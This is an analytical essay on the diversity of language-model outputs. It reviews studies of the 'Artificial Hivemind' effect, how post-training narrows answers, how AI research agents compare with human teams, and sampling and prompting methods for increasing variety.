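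The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns the similarities into an effective number. It puts the similarity of every pair among n texts into a matrix, divides the matrix by n, and treats the resulting eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> as if they were shares:

exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>).

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the number of texts if no two have anything in common. Unlike a count of ideas, it takes into account how different the texts are, so a set of metaphors about rivers and tides scores lower than one about rivers and thieves. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents this as its advantage over older diversity measures used in ecology, which ignore how similar two species are.

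The accuracy of the Vendi score depends on the similarity values used to compute it. Suppose ten answers contain ten different ideas, but each pair has a similarity of 0.7 because all ten respond to the same request in the same style. The Vendi score is then only 3.2, and at a similarity of 0.8 it is 2.4.

Researchers can also compare how models reach their answers by studying the reasoning traces that many models write before answering. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels each sentence of a trace by type of step and compares the order of the steps across models. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) turns traces into sequences of actions and measures how much the next action varies given the current one. *PLDiv* (2026) treats a trace as an ordered series of states and tests whether diversity measures change when many traces converge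 on one strategy. The labels for steps and actions capture the form of the reasoning better than its content. Two copies can both plan, calculate and check while pursuing different hypotheses, or reach the same hypothesis through different steps.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare answers from more than 70 language models. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer. They chose 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, with randomness set fairly high. They report detailed results for 25 models.

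Each model's answers to the same request were very alike. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if the models had similar training.

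In one experiment, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. Their 1,250 answers, plotted in two dimensions, formed two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer than those in the original study. They had another model, Claude Fable 5, read each of the 750 answers and record what it compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. Sculptors came next with 18.4 per cent, then pickpockets with 16.4 per cent and weavers with 13.6 per cent. There were 37 comparisons in all, and 23 of them appeared in fewer than seven answers each. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers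 offered a choice of several metaphors.)

The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters Jiang and colleagues had described. Original data that Jiang's team shared had the same pattern. Among 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. A two-dimensional plot can easily mislead here because it leaves out much of the variation between embeddings. In Schaeffer's data, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of it.

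The models look little more varied after this correction. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 when Schaeffer and colleagues counted every metaphor in every answer, but much of that variety came from five models that tended to offer lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river, the effective number was 1.86, and only 11 of the 37 comparisons appeared. A laboratory that asked each copy for its single best proposal would be in a similar position to someone who read only those 617 answers.

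Time was also an unusually narrow topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven others, including love, travel and the Internet, and within each model the answers about time were the most alike. When each answer was labelled by its core idea, the effective number of ideas averaged 3.34 across all twelve topics. The most common idea made up 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified, though about a fifth could not.

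### Choosing a baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to using randomly paired answers as a baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen levels have almost nothing in common, so their similarity score is close to zero. Two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a format and some vocabulary, no matter who writes them. A better baseline is the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief.

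Schaeffer and colleagues calculated this baseline from the original models' answers. When a language model labelled the ideas, the median similarity between different ideas was 0.70, and 20 per cent of pairs were above 0.8. When a clustering program found the groups instead, the median was 0.72, and 32 per cent of pairs were above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

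However, Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8. If 20 to 32 per cent of different-idea pairs do so, then at least 43 to 52 per cent of Jiang's pairs must have contained the same idea. This rough estimate assumes that two different ideas from one model are no more alike than two from different models, but a model's consistent style could make them more alike.

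The evidence for convergence between models also lacks a human baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 from 25 models and found that they came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct ideas, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people who think differently.

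Both cases lack human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they do not claim to have refuted the idea.

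Jiang and colleagues seem to accept part of the criticism. One version of their paper describes two "visually prominent regions" in a plot and calls the random pairs only a reference for the scale of similarity. The version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote makes the stronger claim that the answers "form just two primary clusters".

### Comparisons with people

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026), Davey, Adelöw and colleagues compared models' answers with people's across a broad range of requests. They used 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered for an open collection of chatbot conversations, and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

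The human figure supports Schaeffer's point about baselines, since people who answered the same request were far more alike than random pairs of texts, though the models were even more alike. Using different models instead of copies of one model narrows the gap with people by slightly over half, from 0.200 to 0.093. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of one model as equivalent to a group of different people, and Davey and colleagues consider it fairer to compare different models with different people. By that comparison, people were more varied in all of the 13 languages except Basque.

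The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which can affect similarity scores. To check for this effect, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and measured how many four-character sequences two answers shared, without using embeddings. Answers from one model still overlapped about twice as much as answers from different people (0.268 against 0.130). The human baseline comes from only about three people per request, and the study included no commercial models.

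Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested many more people but used narrower tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. The tests ask for unusual uses of an everyday object, a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and ten words as unrelated as possible. The models were individually about as original as the people, but much less varied as a group. The table gives the average difference between two respondents, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

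| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The second row shows that the gap on the object test fell by about half with only one-word answers, so answer format explains much of it. Format is a less likely explanation for the rest of that gap and for the gaps on the word tests, where everyone answers in the same format. Wenger and Kenett also found that five Llama models were almost as varied as the seven unrelated ones (0.441 against 0.445 on a longer list of objects), so a common developer made little difference, as with shared mistakes.

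These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a more recent experiment reached a similar result. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, some of them with help from AI. They then described each participant's background to a model and had it write in that person's place, which made the pools comparable in size and varied the prompts. Every simulated pool was still less diverse than every human one. The most diverse simulated pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3 per cent of the diversity of the metaphors people wrote without AI. The result comes from a preprint and covers only one kind of writing, but copies with identical instructions would lack the variety that these prompts supplied.

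Dong and Yakura also found that people who received ideas from AI wrote more similar metaphors than people who worked alone. When the AI only polished people's own ideas, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without it, so the narrowing came mainly from the model supplying the ideas.

### Variety and quality

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average number of distinct answers out of ten fell from 5.66 for the smallest model to 3.03 for the largest. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Llama was an exception, as its largest model, with 405 billion weights, averaged 3.20, more than the 2.49 of a 70-billion-weight model.

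A weak model can seem varied because it produces nonsense. Davey and colleagues found that their smallest models scored as diverse in several languages because they wrote incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined novelty and quality in the benchmark's other score. This score gives no credit for repeated ideas and gives less weight to each further answer, assuming an 80 per cent chance that a user asks for another. The smallest Llama model gave more distinct answers than any other model, 6.74 out of ten, but scored only 2.81 out of 10 on this measure, below GPT-4o's 3.27. The smallest Gemma model, with 5.66 distinct answers, had the highest score, 4.63. A small model's extra variety can therefore be useful, but a count of distinct answers doesn't show whether it is.

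Newer models seem to have the same problem. Among the models Schaeffer tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with Jiang's results. The tasks and models differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Why typical answers win

The leading explanation for this narrowness is post-training, the stage when developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. They then use preference optimization, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

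Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind NoveltyBench) argued in 2025 that this favours typical answers because people do. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that raters tend to prefer text to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias, because the ratings accurately reflect what people prefer.

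A simplified model shows how a mild preference can narrow the output. Suppose an answer has an original probability p and receives a reward r. In the standard mathematical account of preference optimization, its new probability is proportional to

p × e<sup>r/β</sup>,

where a smaller β lets training move the model further. If the answers are equally good, and the reward reflects only how typical they are, it can take the form r = α ln p. The new probability is then proportional to p<sup>1 + α/β</sup>. Since the exponent is greater than 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

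For example, if four ideas have original probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, an exponent of 3 changes these to 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent, and the effective number of ideas falls from 3.6 to 2.4. The same process can make different models more alike. If two models learned the same original probabilities from similar text, the chance that they propose the same idea rises from 30 to 49 per cent. This fits the earlier finding by Goel and colleagues that some separately developed models became more similar after instruction tuning.

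In this model, rare ideas become less likely but never impossible, so enough copies could still find them. Real post-training can narrow the answers more drastically. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when tuned models were asked to choose among options that should have been equally likely, more than 94 per cent of calls gave the same one. On some requests, the gap in the models' internal scores was equivalent to odds of more than a million to one, so thirty thousand copies would probably all give the same answer.

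Direct comparisons support the view that post-training reduces variety. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared untuned models with their tuned versions on Reddit conversations, and the untuned model gave more varied replies in every pair. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that a model kept its diversity through supervised fine-tuning and lost it during preference optimization. Afterwards, for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test, the model's answers to each question all meant the same thing.

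But the bias towards typical text cannot be the whole explanation, because some models lose their variety before they are trained on preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three stages of post-training. The ordinary assistant lost most of its diversity during preference optimization, while the version trained to reason at length lost most of its diversity earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Both ended up about equally diverse, and the loss was more in meaning than in wording.

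Repetitive example answers can also narrow a model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A developer could remove those stories without changing how anyone rates answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the data, a tuned model's outputs can instead be more varied than the human texts they should resemble.

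## Do AI researchers pursue a narrower range of ideas and methods?

Language models can produce a narrow range of ideas in research as well as in creative writing, even when they have a specific problem and a literature to work from. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as making language models more factual or better at coding. Each request included ten papers drawn at random from a relevant pool and the titles of all previous ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. On average, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct.

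Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the one before, so the running total of distinct ideas rose at first and then levelled off. Over the whole run, one idea in twenty was new, and the rate was lower towards the end. Separate copies with no list of earlier titles would probably have repeated ideas even more often.

The count of distinct ideas depends on the rule for duplicates. Si and colleagues compared embeddings and rejected any idea whose cosine similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after looking at sample pairs. As the list grows, this rule becomes more likely to reject a new idea by accident. Suppose a new idea has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 0.8 with each of 200 earlier ideas, independently. The rule would then wrongly reject it 87 per cent of the time. Part of the levelling-off may therefore come from the rule, so 200 is not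 a reliable estimate of how many distinct ideas the model could produce.

That model dates from June 2024. Later systems seem to have a similar weakness, although the evidence is less direct. *IDEAgent* (2026) reports that existing systems for generating research ideas often produce similar ideas. *MLS-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents, especially weaker ones, are better at adjusting settings and applying known techniques than at proposing and testing new methods. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), the best scores for ideas levelled off among the models with the most recent training data, at least when models did not look up literature themselves. But those scores measure the quality of ideas, and a model could score higher without producing a wider range of them.

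### Original one at a time

A model's ideas can seem original even if it keeps repeating them. In the main experiment by Si and colleagues, 79 researchers rated ideas without knowing who had written them, and scored the model's ideas almost one point higher for novelty, on a ten-point scale, than ideas from human experts. But repetition across thousands of ideas could not lower the scores, because Si and colleagues had removed duplicates before choosing the model's 49 ideas, and each reviewer saw only two to seven ideas.

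The model's advantage did not last once people tried the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When other researchers reviewed the results, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Generating thousands of ideas is also useful only if somebody can pick out the good ones, which takes research taste. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own ideas by comparing them in pairs. When the researchers tested this method on ideas that reviewers had rated highly or poorly, it put 53.3 per cent of them in the correct half, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One of the researchers also chose 49 of the model's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them matched the model's own choice. Human reviewers found the task hard too, agreeing with each other only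 56.1 per cent of the time.

### One model and 164 human teams

Researchers who agree on a question can still analyse the data in different ways. In the #fincap project, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European share-index futures. Each hypothesis stated that some feature of the market had not changed over time. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and a description of the data, and collected results from 158 runs. The model wrote the code, and the three researchers ran it on their own computers because the data were confidential.

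The table shows the estimated percentage change per year. The spread is the difference between the 10th and 90th percentile estimates.

| Feature of the market | Median, GPT-5.2 | Median, human teams | Spread, GPT-5.2 | Spread, human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realized spread (a trading cost) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
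| Realized spread for clients | −0.8 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Share of client trades using market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

GPT-5.2's estimates were less spread out than the human teams' on five of the six hypotheses, mainly because it produced fewer extreme results. One human team put the change in market efficiency at more than 74,000 per cent a year, while the model's highest estimate was 213 per cent. The middle half of the model's estimates spanned a narrower range than the middle half of the human teams' on only three hypotheses. The two sets of results differed by more than chance would explain on every hypothesis except the first one about realized spread.

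The model's analyses were much more uniform than its estimates. All 158 runs measured the change in market efficiency by fitting a straight-line trend, which only 36 per cent of human teams did. Most of the other teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. None of the runs removed or capped extreme values, but a third of the teams did. Only two runs worked with daily figures, compared with about a third of the teams. The runs did vary on some choices. For example, they split almost evenly between measuring trading volume in euros and in contracts, while 70 per cent of the teams used contracts.

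These habits can change the answer. Huang and colleagues matched each run and each team to the nearest of 1,440 standard analyses of market efficiency and recalculated the results. The median estimate was then an annual rise of 3.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 and an annual fall of 4.8 per cent for the human teams. The medians for the eight best teams were close to those for all 164, so weak human work does not seem to explain the gap.

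Three earlier models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, chose similar analyses. Since OpenAI made all four, the comparison doesn't show whether a mixed team would have analysed the data in more ways. The measurements were also not quite equivalent, because the teams reported their own choices in a survey, while GPT-5.2 identified the model's choices by reading the code.

### When agreement is a good sign

Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human results an "AI error", but acknowledge that the humans may have been wrong. Some human teams chose to average daily relative changes and compound them over a year. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the market-efficiency results, this method produced enormous falls, which they attribute to a bias in the method. GPT-5.2 never used it, so its runs agreed partly because they all avoided a mistake that some people made.

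Disagreement between runs can also be a bad sign. A tenth of the runs estimated that the share of client trades using market orders grew by 120 per cent a year or more, a rate no share can sustain for long. Nearly all of this scatter disappeared when Huang and colleagues recalculated the results from the recorded choices, so it must have come from something else in the code, perhaps simple mistakes. A laboratory would be wrong to take it for a variety of approaches.

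All 158 runs left extreme values in the data. This may have been sensible restraint or a shared oversight, and the results alone are not enough to tell which. The runs' agreement provides little more evidence that the decision was right than one run would.

### Many analyses, similar conclusions

A study of immigration and public opinion appears to contradict the #fincap result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used a project in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, ran each 20 times, and compared the runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

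Claude Code tried about 53 versions of the analysis per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. In all three groups, most versions showed no clear effect. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs, three of the 20 Codex runs and eight of 72 human teams concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse.

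This conclusion depends heavily on the number of analyses. The researchers also compared the analyses in pairs, dividing the number of choices that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The typical overlap was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams, so by this measure Codex's analyses were much less varied than people's.

Neither measure separates variety within a run from variety between runs. If each run tried the same 53 versions, the whole set would look varied, but the second run would add nothing to the first. A laboratory that runs many copies needs to know how much the runs differ. Some choices were consistent across runs. Every Claude Code run analysed attitudes to jobs, income differences and housing, and every plan by either agent included a comparison of different sources of immigration data. Only two Claude Code runs and one Codex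 run included Eastern Europe, compared with a quarter of the human teams. But the runs differed in some important ways, such as which statistical model they used.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues recorded one set of choices per run for each hypothesis, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted every version that a run tried. A model can strongly prefer one main analysis and still test many alternatives if it has time. The agents in the immigration study were also newer and could search the web. The original research was already public, so these agents may have agreed with people partly because they had read it.

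The agents overlapped more with each other than with the human teams, even though different companies made them. The typical overlap was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, 0.45 between Codex and the human teams, and 0.38 between Claude Code and the human teams. When the agents combined several survey questions into one measure of support for social policy, their results differed from the human teams' results in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents used a more uniform selection of questions. The agents may have made the same mistake, but the experiment cannot show whether they did, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social policy.

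In a separate test with a clearer standard, the agents had to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier study of the same question. With the original code, they reproduced all of them except for one marker of statistical significance. The published table gave that figure two stars, but by the table's own key it deserved only one, which is what every run reported. The agents could agree on the correct answer because the code and the arithmetic determined it, whatever habits the models shared.

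### One instruction for every copy

Copies can also share an error that comes from their instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore several defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. Most of these runs had not defined in advance what would count as support. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five.

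An instruction that only described the researcher as an opponent of immigration had little effect on either agent's conclusions. The danger is therefore greatest when someone asks for a particular result. If a laboratory did this with thousands of copies of a model that complied as readily as Claude Code did, nearly all of them could reach the same unjustified conclusion, and their varied analyses would make it look well supported.

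### Does wider exploration lead to better results?

A narrow range of methods matters less if the methods work. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether variety improves results by giving three agents eight machine-learning problems, each with working code to improve and a budget of 100 attempts. The AI Scientist tests many ideas in parallel, AIDE branches out from its earlier attempts, and Claude Code was told to keep refining one line of work. For each run, the researchers converted every version of the code into an embedding and measured diversity as the average distance of the embeddings from their centre.

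More diverse runs did better on five of the eight problems. The correlation between diversity and performance was 0.84 for continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones) and 0.63 for learning from few examples, but it was slightly negative for two other problems. Each correlation comes from only 15 runs.

Zou and colleagues also suggest, on thin evidence, that more diverse agents tend to do better when the underlying model is the same. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, The AI Scientist was somewhat more diverse than AIDE and had the best result on four problems, while AIDE had the best on two. With GPT-5, the two agents were almost equally diverse and had one best result each. The agents also differed in other ways; for example, AIDE could edit only one file at a time. Claude Code had the lowest diversity by far, but it used a different model and completed only 7 per cent of its attempts,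 so it had little chance to explore or improve.

A second paper called *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) removed most of these differences. Six agents all used GPT-5.4 and the same software for editing code and running experiments. Each agent attempted each of 18 problems three times, for 324 runs in total. This time, the researchers found no significant link between the number of distinct kinds of solution a run tried and how much it improved the code. Runs did better if they improved early, moved far from the original code and concentrated on a few directions.

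The two papers measure diversity differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose an agent keeps developing one idea, so that five versions of its code lie at distances of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 along a straight line. Their average distance from their centre is 12. Another agent tries five unrelated ideas, each at a distance of 10 from the original code and at right angles to the others. Their average distance from the centre is only about 9. The single idea would score as more diverse on the first paper's measure, while the five ideas would score higher on a count of distinct solutions. The first result may therefore partly reflect how far the agents moved from their starting point. An agent may also move far because it has found something useful and can keep building on it.

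Variety still helped in the controlled study and, as on Hong and Page's ring, it helped most when the current approach had run out of improvements. One of the study's two best agents kept any change that improved the result and discarded the rest. It did well on problems where many small changes helped, but got stuck where few did. The researchers built another agent that started the same way but explored several directions once progress stopped, and it outperformed all six original agents.

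The best causal evidence that variety helps comes from a Meta study, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). It analysed about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, and measured the variety of model designs among the first few solutions, usually five, that each agent planned. Agents with more variety won medals more often. The stronger language models planned 3.5 different designs on average and the weaker ones 2.8, so greater ability did not narrow the range here, although it often does in writing.

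In 22 of the competitions, Audran-Reiss and colleagues then deliberately reduced the variety by telling agents running on DeepSeek R1 to propose ideas similar to their earlier ones. An agent's first five plans included at most two designs in 70 per cent of these competitions, up from 40 per cent. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 points with another.

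The researchers removed the encouragement to be different along with guidance to try a simple solution first and more advanced ones later, and removing that guidance may have caused some of this loss. The experiment also shows only that agents do worse with less variety than usual, not that they would do better with more. The benchmarks' starting points may matter too. An agent on MLE-bench has to choose an approach from scratch, so five similar plans leave other approaches untried. On FML-bench, it begins with a working method, so there is more to gain from improving that method.

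### Human scientists who use AI

People who adopt the same tools may also converge. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million research papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026). According to Physics World, the papers appeared between 1980 and 2025 and came from physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. A language model identified the papers that had used AI, with an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1 when checked against expert labels. The F1 score combines the share of flagged papers that had used AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged.

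Zhao (2026) reports in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received five times as many citations, and reached leading positions sooner. Yet their research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes what the researchers call "lonely crowds", popular topics that attract many papers whose authors interact little with each other's work.

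This is only indirect evidence about a workforce of AI copies. The study counts any use of AI, including early machine-learning methods that classified images or fitted data but did not suggest research questions. People chose the topics, and their tools did not all share one set of weights. The scientists who adopted AI may also have been more ambitious or better funded, which would raise their output whether or not the tools helped.

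The narrowing more likely occurs because AI methods work best where data are plentiful, which leads scientists to choose the same well-documented problems. The University of Chicago's account recommends rewarding research in areas with little data. AI agents could also favour well-documented problems if a laboratory judged them by quick, measurable results, and a team of different models would then have the same incentive as a team of copies of one model.

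## Can prompts, personas and sampling settings make one model's copies think differently?

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city, although it can name thousands of others. If a laboratory's copies likewise keep proposing the same few research methods when they know others, the laboratory may get more variety by changing the sampling settings, rewording the request, or telling each copy to answer as a different kind of expert. These remedies leave the model's weights unchanged and cost less than retraining.

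### Raising the temperature

The sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours the most probable words. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature makes them more even.

In principle, a higher temperature could reverse the narrowing from post-training. In the earlier example of four ideas, training raised each idea's probability to the power 3. If the software chose between whole ideas, a temperature of 3 would restore the original mix. But it chooses one word or fragment at a time from tens of thousands, most of which would make no sense there.

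Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 90 per cent, nine sensible alternatives have 1 per cent each, and 10,000 nonsensical words share the last 1 per cent equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the combined share of the nine alternatives from 9 to 18 per cent, and that of the nonsensical words from 1 to 43 per cent.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined 14 models and found that a few acceptable words get most of the probability, while many other acceptable words are scattered among unacceptable ones far down the ranking. Software that discards every word below some point in the ranking must therefore lose some acceptable words or keep some unacceptable ones. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 90 per cent of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still generate only 12 per cent of the acceptable answers.

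To estimate how much variety the cutoffs miss, the researchers had a language model judge which words could lead to a valid answer. They sampled only from those words for the first two steps, then continued normally. The answers had an embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cutoff and 0.25 for no cutoff, each tuned to give valid answers at least 80 per cent of the time. The scores varied by 0.11 to 0.15 either way, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that the model gives some probability to good alternatives that ordinary sampling seldom reaches.

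### The dispute over min-p

Min-p, described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), is a cutoff intended to make high temperatures usable. It discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable word's. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to complete a sentence about rainbows by naming what is dispersed. At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3 per cent. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4 per cent, with 8.1 per cent for "sunlight" and 3.4 per cent for "water". If the fraction is 0.1, the cutoff is then 3.44 per cent, so min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". When no word is much more probable than the others, the cutoff is lower and min-p keeps more words.

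A cutoff can only remove words, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that cutoffs reduce diversity. Any gain in variety from min-p must therefore come from the higher temperature it makes tolerable. Nguyen and colleagues compared min-p with top-p, an older cutoff that keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a set total. They tested the model Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a temperature of 1.5, the model solved 18.4 per cent of the problems with min-p and only 0.7 per cent with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved about 35 per cent with either cutoff, so min-p reduced the damage from a high temperature but did not remove it.

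Nguyen and colleagues also reported that people preferred stories written with min-p for both quality and diversity. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found that this analysis had left out a third of the ratings, those for sampling with no cutoff. They compared min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one of the 12 comparisons clearly favoured min-p, the one for quality at a temperature of 3.

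The critics also ran nine models, each before and after instruction tuning, on GSM8K with a wide range of settings. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that when each sampling method's settings were tuned equally, the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions. Top-p did better for the other three. In a second run with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two of them.

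Nguyen and colleagues have since added the missing ratings and run a second study with human readers, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues say that in this second study, min-p beat other sampling methods only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. The two accounts are partly compatible, because min-p can keep text coherent at very high temperatures, but a laboratory that can choose the temperature seems to gain little from it.

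### Asking for several answers at once

Unlike sampling settings, a prompt can change which answers are typical. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute narrow output to raters' preference for typical text, and they ask the model for several answers with the probability of each. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke.

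They argue that a request for one joke brings out the most typical joke, while a request for a set with probabilities brings out the most typical set, which resembles the range of jokes in the model's original training data. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. When asked directly, it kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas. The user can also ask only for answers with probabilities below some limit, and a lower limit gives more variety.

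For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct requests. The gains were smaller when people rated pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

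Asking for a list produced almost all of the gain for jokes, while the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that requesting all the answers in one prompt gave a more diverse set than requesting one or two at a time.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking for too many answers in one list lowered their quality, so they usually asked for five. Even with five answers, the basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Having larger models reason before listing, or extend the list over several turns, raised quality. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

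The extra variety helped in at least one practical task. The researchers trained small models on sets of 1,000 mathematics questions written by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before this training, the models averaged 32.8 per cent on mathematics tests. Their average fell to 30.6 per cent with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 per cent with questions from plain lists and 36.1 per cent with questions from lists with probabilities.

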